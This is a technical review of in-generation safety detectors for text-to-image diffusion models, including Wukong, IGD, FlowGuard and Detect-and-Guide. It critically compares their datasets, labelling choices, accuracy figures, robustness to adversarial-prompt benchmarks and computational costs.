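Liu and his co-authors based their prompts on the method used to build CoPro, a dataset that accompanies the text filter *Latent Guard* (2024). For CoPro, researchers gave a language model a concept and asked for a caption of up to 20 words containing that exact term. They then had the model write a safe counterpart. Each label describes the prompt rather than the image, so a caption about a knife can count as unsafe even if the picture shows someone slicing bread.

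Liu and his co-authors built their own dataset, Wukong-demons. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that handles both text and images, to list about 50 visual concepts for each of the seven harms and write 20 prompts per concept, which gave 7,640 prompts. They generated ten images per prompt with SDXL, using different seeds, for a total of 76,400. Generating these would take one GPU about a week at the speeds they report. GPT-4o-mini then labeled every image yes or no for each harm and added a short explanation.

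It found 54.3% of the pictures unsafe, but the share varies widely between categories:

| Category of the prompt | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|
| Violence | 83.0% |
| Sexual | 70.2% |
| Self-harm | 58.2% |
| Shocking | 52.4% |
| Illegal activity | 47.2% |
| Hate | 47.1% |
| Harassment | 20.6% |

Harassment is probably low because a single picture can rarely show it. The researchers used 70% of the dataset for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, and added an equal number of COCO captions to the training and validation parts.

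Earlier, *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) had generated ten pictures from each of 1,334 prompts with three versions of Stable Diffusion, and scored each prompt by the share of pictures that the built-in safety checker flagged. This share measures how risky a prompt is, but training a detector on activations requires a label for each run. For a prompt with a share of 0.4, that means identifying which four of the ten runs produced the flagged pictures.

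The Wukong paper includes two pictures meant to show how much the seed matters. The prompt describes someone tracing their fingers over another person's bare skin, and both pictures show only hands. GPT-4o-mini rated one as safe and the other as sexual, because the hands suggested intimacy. The ratings may reflect a real difference between the pictures or a fairly arbitrary decision about a borderline case. Wukong learns the labeller's standards and mistakes, and labellers can differ as much as NudeNet and Qwen-VL did on FLUX.

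### How often prompt labels are wrong

Labelling every picture in Wukong-demons by its prompt would have made 45.7% of the labels wrong, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. On I2P, 82.8% of prompts produced at least one unsafe picture in ten attempts, but only 32.3% of all pictures were unsafe. Those prompts therefore produced an average of about four unsafe pictures each. A text filter gives the same answer for all ten pictures from a prompt, so it will be wrong about some of them whenever the prompt produces both safe and unsafe pictures.

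The mismatch can be far larger with current image models. For *InGuard* (2026), researchers at Alibaba generated a picture for every prompt in several safety benchmarks and had a vision-language model check them. On I2P's sexual prompts, it flagged 16.5% of pictures from Z-Image-Turbo, 12.8% from HunyuanImage-2.1 and 3–5% from three other models. MMA-Diffusion's adversarial prompts, tuned against older versions of Stable Diffusion, produced unsafe pictures only 1.2% of the time on FLUX.2-klein. If all these prompts were labelled unsafe, a probe trained on that model's activations would learn what counts as unsafe almost entirely from harmless pictures.

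That is a mistake if the operator wants to withhold only unsafe images, which requires labels for the images themselves. If the operator wants to refuse people who ask for pornography, the prompt's label is the relevant one, even when the model draws something innocent.

It is less certain that Wukong learned to tell seeds apart. The researchers tested it on one random seed per prompt, so they never compared its scores for a safe and an unsafe picture from the same prompt. Its accuracy on the Wukong-demons test set was 94.5%. If half of that set was COCO captions, as in training, and Wukong classified all of them correctly, its accuracy on the harmful prompts was 89%. Calling all of the pictures from those prompts unsafe would give only 54%. But a detector that used only the prompt could do as well as Wukong if most prompts nearly always gave the same result. A better test, which the dataset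 already allows, would use the prompts that gave both safe and unsafe pictures and count how often the unsafe picture scores higher than the safe one.

### A bloody prompt for one step

The researchers showed with a simple test why an early check might work. They began generating an image from a prompt about a girl covered in blood in a bathroom, then switched after one step to "A dog is on the grass" for the remaining steps. The finished image still contained blood.

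The switch gives causal evidence that the first step changed the outcome, whereas a successful probe shows only that information is present at a certain step. It is only one example, though, and blood may be an unusually favourable choice. The early steps settle the broad layout, and a large red area that survives from the first step could easily turn into blood later. A weapon or an exposed body part depends more on its shape, so it might not survive the same switch.

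At step 1, Wukong has a modest AUROC of above 0.7 on all three datasets. It peaks within the first ten steps. Text filters, which use only the prompt, score between 0.66 and 0.78 on Wukong-demons, so the signal at step 1 could come entirely from the prompt. The improvement over the following steps is better evidence that Wukong uses information from the picture.

### Against text filters

The table gives the AUROC of Wukong and three of the seven text filters tested. A vision-language model labelled the finished pictures in every case.

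| Prompts | Wukong | OpenAI's moderation service | GPT-4o-mini | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong-demons | 0.955 | 0.783 | 0.742 | 0.693 |
| CoPro | 0.936 | 0.838 | 0.823 | 0.744 |
| I2P | 0.877 | 0.818 | 0.713 | 0.616 |

GPT-4o-mini wrote the Wukong-demons prompts, but when it judged only the prompt, it was poor at predicting the kind of verdict it gives on the image. The prompt evidently leaves much of the image's content undetermined.

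Wukong has an advantage in this comparison because it trained on this type of label and OpenAI's moderation service didn't. CoPro is also similar to the training data, since a language model wrote both sets of prompts by a similar method. On I2P, which consists of prompts from real users, Wukong's lead over OpenAI's service shrinks to 0.06. I2P is probably the best guide of the three to how Wukong would perform in practice.

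Wukong's reported recall of 90.6% on Wukong-demons may also overstate the share of unsafe pictures it catches. Latent Guard's recall and AUROC are identical to four decimal places on all three datasets, as happens when a filter answers only yes or no and the researchers average recall over the safe and unsafe classes. If they also averaged Wukong's recall this way, its published accuracy, precision and recall together imply that it caught roughly 83% of unsafe pictures.

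On adversarial prompts, the researchers report that Wukong achieves an AUROC of 0.83 for MMA-Diffusion, 0.88 for SneakyPrompt and 0.92 for Ring-A-Bell. No text filter exceeds 0.66. The values reported for a simple list of forbidden words, 0.25, 0.18 and 0.33, can hardly be right. The researchers explain them by saying that the prompts contain no forbidden words, but then the list would give every prompt the same score and its AUROC would be 0.5. To reach 0.18, it would have to flag most of the safe pictures and hardly any of the unsafe ones. The figures may be some other measure, such as recall. Tests by Li and colleagues on SDXL do independently support Wukong's robustness. It caught 80% of Ring-A-Bell prompts and 82% of MMA-Diffusion prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%.

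The paper pools Wukong's category scores over all seven harms, so it doesn't show which ones Wukong detects best. With labels as uneven as those for violence and harassment, the pooled figures could hide large differences between harms.

### Six seconds saved, an eighth of a second spent

On the researchers' GPU, startup takes 0.40 seconds, each full pass through the U-Net takes 0.14 seconds, and decoding takes 0.46 seconds. A 50-step image therefore takes about 7.9 seconds to generate, and an image filter can start only after that. Wukong finishes classifying after 1.9 seconds, so each image it stops saves about 6 seconds, or 76% of the generation time.

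The classifier takes 0.12 seconds, nearly as long as a full U-Net pass, and it runs on every request. If Wukong stops fewer than about 2% of requests, it uses more computing time than it saves. If 1% of requests are unsafe, Wukong would add an average of about 0.06 seconds per request, unless it replaced an image filter that took at least that long per image.

Other methods give broadly similar savings. Li and colleagues stop at step 15 of 50, which saves 61% to 72% of the time on each intercepted picture. *InGuard*'s check during sampling skips 50% to 55.6% of the steps.

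It is unclear whether Wukong could replace an image filter. The abstract claims comparable accuracy, but an appendix explains that the researchers didn't compare the two directly. Their test couldn't have shown which was more accurate anyway, because a vision-language model supplied the ground-truth labels, and that same model would have scored almost perfectly as an image filter.

An operator can't simply run an ordinary image filter earlier, because such filters do little better than guessing on pictures that are still noisy, according to *FlowGuard* (2026). *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets around this by estimating the finished picture during sampling, decoding the estimate and scoring it with two image safety checkers. It then trains a probe to reproduce the scores directly. Scoring the estimates gives a label for each point in a run instead of one at the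 end, although the checkers have to work from a rough estimate.

### A test by other researchers

Li and colleagues ran Wukong on five image models, using six sets of nudity prompts and two sets of violence prompts. The table shows the percentage of unsafe prompts caught at a false-positive rate of 5%, with nudity and violence weighted equally.

| Image model | Wukong | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
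| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 84.2 | 94.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 86.9 | 94.8 |
| SDXL | 80.0 | 94.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 77.6 | 92.4 |
| Z-Image | 76.2 | 95.8 |

The last two are diffusion transformers, which have no separate cross-attention layer for Wukong to reuse. The main text doesn't explain how the researchers adapted Wukong to them, so the lower figures may be due more to the adaptation than to the underlying idea.

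More importantly, the test counts a prompt as unsafe whatever the picture shows. If Wukong correctly predicts that a sexual prompt will give a harmless picture, the test treats this as a miss. Li and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a failed attack can still spoil the picture's quality. The choice suits their own detector, which they fitted to examples of a concept rather than to labelled results, and also suits detectors trained on prompt-level labels, such as that of Yang and colleagues. No one has yet trained a single detector on both prompt-level and picture-level labels and compared the results picture by picture.

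False alarms are a more serious weakness, and this result depends less on the scoring. On 1,600 harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones, Wukong flagged 20.4% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 18.2% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, even after Li and colleagues had adapted it using 200 similar prompts. The logistic regression flagged 5.3% and 8.3%. A few of these prompts may have produced unsafe pictures, but probably not many, since in Alibaba's tests on other models, no group of harmless prompts had more than 3.2% of its pictures flagged.

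### Other image models and an eighth harm

Liu and his co-authors also tested Wukong on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. The AUROC on Wukong-demons was 0.954 for both, almost the same as for SDXL, and the results on I2P and CoPro were equally close. They present this as evidence of generalisation, but each model must have needed its own trained classifier, because Wukong takes its frozen matrices from the model it monitors and the three models use text vectors of different lengths. As with Attention Head Vectors on Qwen-Image, the experiment shows only that the method works on other models when a classifier is trained for each.

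The researchers didn't hold out a harm category either. All seven appear in training, and I2P covers the same seven. If they split the dataset at random, most of the narrower concepts would also have prompts in both the training and test sets, because each concept has 20.

Adding an eighth harm, such as gambling, seems easy. An operator could encode the word and multiply the encoding by the frozen key matrix to get an eighth query without any training. Going by the equations, the classifier wouldn't need a new output either, since all seven harms share one small network.

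But the shared network receives only the averaged features, not the word that selected them. If "gambling" and "violence" put their weight on the same patches, their scores will be identical. In effect, the network has learned whether the selected patches look like one of the seven harms, so a roulette table would probably get a low score.

The operator would therefore have to train again. At the scale of the original dataset, that means about 1,000 new prompts and 10,000 finished pictures, or 22 hours of computing on one processor. The operator would also have to check the existing 76,400 pictures for gambling. Most of this can run automatically, but it is much more work than averaging ten Attention Head Vectors or learning a concept from a few annotated pictures, as Detect-and-Guide does.

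## Reading the predicted noise or the partly denoised image: IGD and FlowGuard

In-Generation Detection (IGD), by Yang and colleagues, classifies the noise that the network predicts at an early step. FlowGuard turns the unfinished latent into a rough image and classifies that. Neither detector takes the network's attention activations as input. If such detectors work as well as those that use attention activations, an operator has little reason to look inside the network.

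### A faint negative of the picture

IGD takes the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50. This noise has the same shape as the latent, with 4 channels of 64 by 64 positions, or 16,384 numbers. IGD flattens them into a vector and passes it to a five-layer neural network, which classifies it as safe or unsafe. Yang and colleagues trained the network on 1,400 I2P prompts, 200 for each of the seven harms, and 1,400 COCO captions. The training set contained no adversarial prompts.

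The predicted noise depends on what the network expects to draw. Rearranging the mixing formula for diffusion models gives

ε̂ = (zₜ − √aₜ · ẑ₀) / √(1 − aₜ)

where ε̂ is the predicted noise, zₜ the current latent and ẑ₀ the network's implied guess at the finished picture. Early in sampling, √aₜ is small. If it is 0.1, the prediction is about 1.005 · zₜ − 0.1 · ẑ₀, which is the random latent plus a faint negative of the expected picture.

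The choice of random seeds affects how hard the negative is to detect. If every run starts from the same noise, zₜ hardly varies between runs in the first steps, and the differences come almost entirely from the prompt. With a new seed for each run, the classifier has to detect the negative under noise about ten times as strong. Yang and colleagues don't mention seeds in their description of the experiment.

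On plain prompts, AUROC falls from 95.48% at step 5 to 88.28% at step 15, then rises to 96.16% at step 50, whereas most of the other detectors improve or level off during sampling. A shared seed might also explain this pattern, since early predictions would be easy to compare and the comparison would become harder as the pictures developed different layouts. Combining three steps barely helped. Combining all ten tested steps raised AUROC to 99.80%, but this requires waiting until the picture is finished.

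The latent alone is much less informative in the early steps. *SafeRedir* (2026), which redirects unsafe prompts, found that classifiers using only the latent were close to guessing at that stage. Even on MMA-Diffusion's adversarial prompts, their accuracy rarely exceeded 70%. This is consistent with IGD, because the early latent lacks most of the information that the network adds when it processes the prompt.

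A detector with access to both arrays can subtract one from the other and recover ẑ₀. *InGuard* does the equivalent for models that predict velocity, then classifies the estimated clean latent with an 88.6-million-parameter image network. Between 44% and 50% of the way through sampling, its average F1 was only 0.26 to 1.71 percentage points below that of a classifier working on finished pictures. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and is high only if both are high.)

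### Results by harm and attack

The table compares IGD with OpenAI's moderation service on plain I2P prompts, using 100 prompts per harm except for hate, which had 47. All values are percentages, and "false positives" means the false-positive rate at 95% recall.

| Harm | IGD, AUROC | OpenAI, AUROC | IGD, false positives | OpenAI, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 95.92 | 87.35 | 26 | 44 |
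| Violence | 95.35 | 95.61 | 27 | 15 |
| Self-harm | 95.34 | 89.92 | 29 | 33 |
| Harassment | 96.75 | 83.92 | 17 | 59 |
| Hate | 99.68 | 87.46 | 0 | 47 |
| Shocking | 97.52 | 92.59 | 11 | 28 |
| Illegal activity | 93.55 | 84.43 | 26 | 53 |

IGD ranks prompts better than the text filter for six of the seven harms. For violence, the text filter has a slightly higher AUROC and performs clearly better at high recall. The perfect score for hate is probably due in part to the small sample, since the false-positive rate for the same harm is 29.79% with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

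Yang and colleagues rewrote 200 sexual I2P prompts with five attacks. Overall accuracy was 93.94% on these adversarial prompts, compared with 90.96% on plain ones, and ranged from 93.00% to 94.78% across the attacks. The attacks included P4D, an automated search for prompts that break safeguards, and DiffZOO, which needs no access to the model's internals.

It is strange that disguised prompts were easier to detect, but some of them may be rewritten training prompts. IGD missed 12 of the 100 plain sexual prompts in the first test, but only 5 of the 200 plain sexual prompts used to build the attacks. Both samples come from the same category, and the gap is too large to put down to chance. Yang and colleagues state that the 200 prompts don't overlap with the first test set, but they don't mention the training set, which also contains 200 sexual prompts. If the 200 attack prompts do overlap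 with the training set, IGD would still have recognised them through the disguise, but the test would be weaker evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar requests.

### Learning the collection instead of the content

All of IGD's unsafe training examples come from I2P and all of its safe ones from COCO, and the two collections differ in more than safety. According to *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023), the I2P prompts came from users of Stable Diffusion's Discord server, and many ask for an artist's style. One asks for a pizza in the style of Wayne Barlowe and Gustave Moreau. A typical COCO caption is "Rows of motor bikes and helmets in a city".

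Suppose 90% of the unsafe prompts ask for a painting and 90% of the safe ones ask for a photograph. A classifier that recognised only paintings would be 90% accurate without having learned anything about harm. It would flag oil landscapes and pass violent photographs. Predicted noise may make this shortcut easy to learn, because it reflects the colours and textures the network predicts for the image.

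IGD seems to take such a shortcut to some extent. It flags about 89% of plain I2P prompts, although fewer than a third of I2P pictures were unsafe in the tests reported in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*. The share may be different for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but IGD is almost certainly flagging many runs that end in a harmless picture. These alarms are correct according to its training labels. Yang and colleagues define the label as a property of the picture but assign it by the collection the prompt came from, so training does not penalise IGD for recognising the collection.

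Other results show that the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues tested IGD on 500 toxic prompts from the web forum 4chan, which earlier researchers had selected partly because their syntax resembled COCO captions. IGD's accuracy was still 89.70%. It reached 93.19% on 404 prompts from Lexica, a gallery of prompts for image generators, although these are probably closer to I2P in style. Yang and colleagues also trained the classifier to tell the seven harms and the safe class apart. All seven harms come from I2P, so recognising the collection doesn't help to separate them. The classifier still recognised 67.16% of the "shocking" prompts, where guessing would give 12.5%.

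Taking both classes from the same source would remove the confound, and one way to do this is to use pairs. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write a harmless counterpart for each of a set of unsafe prompts, then checked the resulting 905 pairs by hand. Pairs keep most of the subject and style constant, but if a language model writes only the safe half, its writing style becomes a new confound.

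InGuard's dataset avoids this problem for most of its prompts, because the same vision-language model wrote both classes by describing real pictures, some risky and some harmless. Prompts from the same picture stayed together in either the training or the test data. Nobody has trained IGD on such data, though this would be the most direct way to find out how much of its accuracy depends on where the prompts came from.

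IGD flagged about 16% of the harmless but risky-sounding prompts that Li and colleagues used to test Wukong. This held for both image models, and was slightly fewer than Wukong flagged but two to three times as many as the logistic regression on activations. The test is only partial because it covers risky-sounding subjects. Testing whether IGD reacts to I2P's style would require harmless prompts written in that style.

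### A low accuracy can hide a good detector

Yang and colleagues' main comparison makes the text filters look almost useless. These are the averages over plain and adversarial prompts, in percent:

| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC | False positives at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | 92.45 | 96.78 | 16.78 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 61.78 | 91.03 | 39.61 |
| GuardT2I | 58.45 | 92.03 | 35.97 |
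| Aliyun's text moderation | 54.86 | 54.86 | 100.00 |

(GuardT2I turns the prompt's embedding back into ordinary language and looks for harmful meaning there.) IGD leads OpenAI's service by 31 percentage points on accuracy but by less than 6 on AUROC. As with the undisguised prompts alone, most of the gap in accuracy comes from the service's threshold, which an operator could lower. On Ring-A-Bell, the service ranks prompts better than IGD, with an AUROC of 99.97% against 99.02%.

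Aliyun's accuracy and AUROC are identical because the filter outputs only yes or no. With two possible scores, AUROC is the average of the share of unsafe prompts flagged and the share of safe prompts passed, which equals accuracy when the classes are balanced. The last column is 100% for the same reason, since the filter can reach 95% recall only by flagging everything.

The same problem affects IGD. When Yang and colleagues used three layers instead of five, accuracy was 50.15%, about chance, but AUROC rose to 96.47% and the false-positive rate at 95% recall on plain prompts fell from 26.12% to 16.07%. The smaller network ranked the prompts better but had a bad threshold. Yang and colleagues chose five layers based on accuracy. Ten layers did worse than three on both ranking measures, so there is no sign that the task needs a deep network. A linear probe on the predicted noise would have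 been the natural next experiment.

Li and colleagues set their threshold with 200 safe prompts that they hadn't used for fitting. They stop a picture only if at most 14 of the 200 score at least as high. This should keep the false positive rate at or below 7.5% if new safe prompts resemble the 200. The actual rate was 4.2% with activations from steps 5, 10 and 15 together, but 15.9% with step 5 alone, so the rate can go well above the limit when new safe prompts differ from the 200.

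### Noise compared with activations

Li and colleagues compared the detectors at a 5% false-positive rate, which avoids the problem of badly set thresholds. IGD caught 83.5% of unsafe prompts on average over the five image models, slightly more than Wukong's 81.0%. So reading features at a cross-attention layer had no overall advantage over reading the network's output.

The average hides weaker results on the newer models, however:

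| Image model | Numbers in the network's output | Unsafe prompts caught by IGD |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 16,384 | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16,384 | 87.1% |
| SDXL | 65,536 | 83.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 262,144 | 75.9% |
| Z-Image | 262,144 | 79.8% |

Newer models produce larger pictures and use more latent channels. IGD learns separate weights for every number in the output, so larger outputs make it easier to overfit the training set. The last two models also predict velocity instead of noise, so the researchers had to adapt IGD. Their own logistic regression compresses its channel summaries to 128 numbers before fitting. Its results varied much less between models, although it trained on only 144 examples of the concept and 256 safe ones.

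Part of that advantage comes from waiting for later sampling steps. Using step 5 alone, the logistic regression caught 88.4% of nudity prompts and 85.2% of violent ones. If Li and colleagues ran IGD at its usual step 5, activations were only about three percentage points better than predicted noise at the same step.

Activations also seem to retain more of the request. On Z-Image, IGD caught 36.9% of MMA-Diffusion prompts, while Wukong caught 96.3% and the logistic regression 92.9%. In *InGuard*'s tests, however, these prompts produced pornographic pictures only 11.17% of the time on Z-Image-Turbo, a faster related model. A detector that predicts whether the picture will be unsafe should therefore let most of them through, though Li and colleagues count each one it lets through as a miss. For an operator who cares only about the generated pictures, IGD's low figure could be closer to the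 correct detection rate.

### A thumbnail made of weighted sums

*FlowGuard* is also designed to predict the picture, but it works with more than one image model. Latents and decoders differ between models, so a classifier for Stable Diffusion's latents can't process FLUX's. *FlowGuard* therefore converts every latent into a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels and trains one classifier on those pictures.

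The conversion is linear:

x̂ = Wz + b

where z is the latent, x̂ the small picture, and W and b are fitted so that x̂ comes as close as possible to what the model's real decoder would produce. If W could connect every latent number to every pixel, a four-channel latent of 128 by 128 positions would require about 3.2 billion weights. FlowGuard's decoders have between 12 and 310,000 parameters, so they must reuse the same weights across the picture. Twelve is what one would expect for three colours and four channels. Suppose the four latent numbers at one position are 1.0, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and the weights for red are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2. The red value there is 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.02 − 0.08 = 0.14.

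The thumbnails are blurry and have the wrong colours, but people can recognise what they show. The paper reports that 100 pairs of latents and decoded pictures were enough for a surprisingly clear result, although its experiments used 2,000 per model.

FlowGuard converts the noisy latent directly, without first estimating the clean one. Because the map is linear, the result for a latent that is part picture and part noise is

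√aₜ · Wz₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · Wε + b

which is a dimmed thumbnail with coloured speckles on top. FlowGuard then removes fine detail with a low-pass filter. This helps because the speckles vary from pixel to pixel, while skin, sky or a pool of blood covers a larger area. Averaging 16 pixels with independent noise reduces the noise to a quarter and leaves an evenly coloured area unchanged.

The final classifier is a vision transformer, a large image network fine-tuned from general-purpose weights. Only the conversion is linear, so FlowGuard isn't a linear probe.

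### One label for fifty steps

The training data consist of about 23,000 runs of five image models: FLUX.1, FLUX.2, PixArt, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3. A vision-language model labelled each finished picture and was instructed to answer "unsafe" if there was any reasonable doubt. People labelled the test pictures. Because the labels are based on the pictures, two runs from the same prompt can have different labels, as with Wukong.

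The dataset is less exposed to the confound in IGD's training data. The dataset's published examples of safe and unsafe prompts both use prompt-writers' jargon, such as "8k" and "octane render". However, 75% of the FLUX.2 runs are unsafe, compared with 42% of the FLUX.1 runs, so a classifier could gain accuracy by recognising which model generated the image. To counter this, the researchers sampled the training examples evenly by model and class.

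Every step of a run has the label of its finished picture. That is the right target for a prediction, but the early steps may not yet determine whether the picture will be unsafe. If 60% of the runs that look a certain way at step 20 end up unsafe, the best possible score for all of them is 0.6, and any threshold will misclassify some. FlowGuard's training also slightly penalizes the classifier for giving different scores to different steps of the same run. This makes the scores steadier, but it can also make the classifier less likely to revise its score as the picture becomes clearer.

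The researchers introduced the noisy steps gradually, training first on steps 30 to 49 and last on steps 20 to 30. The classifier's average F1 rose from 0.75 at step 10, which was earlier than any step it had trained on, to 0.95 near the end of sampling. A version trained on a fixed noise level did best around steps 20 to 25, at 0.78, and fell to 0.67 on nearly finished pictures, apparently because it had learned to recognize unsafe pictures only at that noise level.

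### Four image models outside the training set

For the main test, FlowGuard classified thumbnails from step 20 of 50. The researchers fitted a new linear map for each unfamiliar model but left the classifier unchanged.

| Image model | In the classifier's training | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt | yes | 87.2% | 93.5% | 0.890 |
| FLUX.1 | yes | 90.7% | 91.7% | 0.897 |
| FLUX.2 | yes | 86.8% | 89.7% | 0.859 |
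| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | yes | 86.1% | 89.0% | 0.880 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | yes | 90.2% | 88.4% | 0.900 |
| SDXL | no | 74.5% | 66.0% | 0.735 |
| Qwen-Image | no | 82.9% | 87.1% | 0.879 |
| Z-Image | no | 89.1% | 84.8% | 0.873 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | no | 80.5% | 65.0% | 0.739 |

This tests transfer, unlike the experiments that fitted new Attention Head Vectors or a new Wukong classifier for each model. FlowGuard does almost as well on Z-Image as on the models in its training set, but it misses about a third of unsafe pictures from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The result for Stable Diffusion 3.5 is surprising, because the training set included Stable Diffusion 3.

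FlowGuard's F1 on Qwen-Image is less impressive than it seems because most of the test pictures are unsafe (496 of 696, according to the published counts), so a detector that flagged every picture would score 0.83. FlowGuard's figures imply that it flagged about 55 of the 200 safe pictures, a false-positive rate of 27%.

On SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, most alarms are still correct, and the main problem is that the classifier misses unsafe pictures. It may still rank unsafe pictures above safe ones but give all pictures from these models lower scores, in which case a new threshold for each model would recover much of the loss. We can't tell whether this is the case without an AUROC.

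FlowGuard reports beating existing detectors by more than 30% in F1, but the comparison is weak because the other detectors are classifiers for finished images and were not trained on noisy thumbnails. One flagged every image from all nine models. Another is listed with 100% recall and 2% precision on Stable Diffusion 3, which is impossible when half the images are unsafe. FlowGuard leaves out IGD and Wukong, citing unavailable data and the methods' inability to work across models.

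Stopping at step 20 saves 60% of the steps for a flagged picture. The linear map reportedly takes 0.2 seconds, compared with 8.1 for the real decoder, and uses over 97% less peak memory. Decoding one picture took 0.46 seconds in the tests of Wukong, so the 8.1 seconds may cover more than one picture, and the time saved per check is probably smaller than it seems.

### What an operator needs to provide

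A probe on activations is specific to one image model, because the channels and heads of another model have different functions. The operator also has to extract values from a particular layer in the middle of the network. Predicted noise and latents are easier to obtain, because they pass through the sampler at every step. InGuard, for example, collects everything its latent detector needs at the point where the sampler updates the latent.

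A detector doesn't necessarily transfer to other image models just because its input is easy to access. InGuard trains a separate latent detector for each image model, on as many as 50,000 labelled runs. At the reported 28 seconds per run for HunyuanImage-2.1, generating 50,000 would take about 16 days on one processor. IGD's classifier depends on the exact size of the output, so a classifier trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 can't be reused on FLUX. Yang and colleagues report similar results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, but they don't say whether they trained a new classifier for each version.

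FlowGuard transfers between models because the linear map converts their latents to the same form. Adding a model requires some latents and their decoded pictures but no safety labels, and all models can share one definition of "unsafe". This would suit a service that offers many models and replaces them often.

A service with only a few models may do better to train separate probes. Li and colleagues' logistic regression requires 400 example runs for each model and concept, and each run can stop at step 15. The 400 runs take about 55 minutes on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The detector then catches 92.4% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false-positive rate, whereas FlowGuard without retraining catches 65.0% of unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The two tests use different prompts and labels, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but even half that gap would justify an hour of computing.

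Latents may have a clearer advantage when users install adapters, which can shift activations away from a probe's training data. An adapter normally changes the denoising network but not the decoder, so FlowGuard's linear map would still produce a valid thumbnail. However, none of these experiments tested an adapter, and one that gave pictures an unfamiliar style could also make FlowGuard's classifier less accurate.

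## Detecting a concept from a few annotated examples: Detect-and-Guide and exemplar packs

Wukong's training set contained 76,400 labelled pictures, and even the logistic regression that needed the least data so far used 400 runs. An operator who wants to block a new kind of picture would rather start from a handful of examples. Attention Head Vectors can build prototypes from 100 prompts or fewer, but only by averaging the vectors of words that name the concept. Three other methods learn from a few annotated pictures, sometimes only one or two, because the image model's own attention layers do most of the detection.

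### Eight pictures and a better "nude person"

A simple way to find nudity in an unfinished picture is to check where cross-attention places the words "nude person". Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detect-and-Guide*, tried this with Stable Diffusion 1.4. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who tested Wukong.) The attention leaked into the background and also highlighted a cat, perhaps because cats don't wear clothes. The researchers therefore kept the network as it was and replaced the vectors for "nude person" with learned ones that correspond to no real words:

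1. Have a language model write prompts with nudity, and generate pictures from them. The researchers chose five unsafe and three safe pictures in various styles, including photographs, paintings and sculptures, some with cats or dogs.
2. Mark the exposed skin with Grounded-SAM, a tool that outlines whatever a text label describes. Extra labels exclude hair and faces. The safe pictures get an empty mask.
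3. Record the features that enter the cross-attention layers at all 50 denoising steps.
4. Start from the vectors for "nude person" and adjust them by gradient descent until the attention map matches the masks. This takes 100 updates per unsafe picture, each using one unsafe and one safe picture.

The loss is the cross-entropy used for a linear probe, computed at each pixel. The label is 1 on exposed skin and 0 elsewhere, and the attention map's value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, replaces the probability. A pixel on the cat with a value of 0.7 has a loss of −ln 0.3, about 1.2. If training lowers the value to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.1. The "one-hot" labels in the published formula presumably treat the background as a second class. The formula seems to count only the pixels with exposed skin, but then the safe pictures would contribute nothing to the loss.

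The researchers used only the layers with 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 attention maps. When they learned the layer weights through training, layers with larger maps got lower weights, and they judged the 64 by 64 maps too noisy.

### Why eight pictures can be enough

Learning this embedding is closely related to training a linear probe. In each attention head, the comparison score between an image patch with features h and a token with embedding c is, up to a constant factor,

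(W_Q h) · (W_K c) = h · (W_Qᵀ W_K c)

where W_Q and W_K are the layer's frozen query and key matrices. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the patch's features. Changing c therefore changes the weights of a linear probe in every head of every selected layer. All these probes depend on the same embedding, which has only 768 numbers per token in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the same embedding serves all 50 steps. That leaves much less room for overfitting than separate weights for each head and step would. The finished map isn't linear, though, because the scores still go through a softmax.

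The masks also give each picture many labels instead of one. In a layer with 32 by 32 positions, eight pictures at 50 steps give 409,600 labelled positions. Most of these are near-copies of their neighbours, so the effective number is much smaller, though still far more than eight. However, the masks don't add variety. The detector is trained on only five unsafe scenes, so it may fail on bodies, poses or styles that differ from those examples.

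### A map without a measured accuracy

Li and colleagues treat map values above 0.5 as a sign of nudity. They show convincing maps for pictures outside the training set, and the prompt "a nude wall" produces only a few values that high. But they don't report recall, the false-positive rate, or how well the maps overlap with correct masks.

The method rescales the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then applies a threshold of 0.5. If it rescales each map separately, every picture, even a harmless landscape, will have at least one position above the threshold. An alarm would then have to depend on the size of the region above the threshold, and the paper doesn't set a minimum size.

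The best evidence that the maps locate unsafe content is indirect. Detect-and-Guide uses them to restrict an existing suppression method to the unsafe region and to set its strength there. With SLD, which steers sampling away from unsafe content, this raised the share of NudeNet detections removed on sexual I2P prompts from 81% to 98%. Harmless COCO pictures also changed less, with their FID relative to the original model's output falling from 41.14 to 28.04 (FID measures the distance between two sets of pictures and is 0 if they are identical). Maps that marked random regions would be unlikely to improve both results.

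But an FID above 0 also means that the method alters harmless pictures, since the pictures for COCO captions would otherwise be identical to the originals. This isn't surprising, because the method edits wherever the map exceeds 0.01, a much lower threshold than the 0.5 used for detection.

Detect-and-Guide also suppresses exposed female chests more than male ones. In the main test, which used a different suppression method, SEGA, it reduced detections of female chests from 838 to 47, but of male chests only from 91 to 32. On Ring-A-Bell, 206 of 2,496 detections of female chests remained, compared with 166 of 266 for male chests. The five unsafe training pictures may have shown mostly women, but SEGA has a similar gap without the maps, so the steering could cause much of it.

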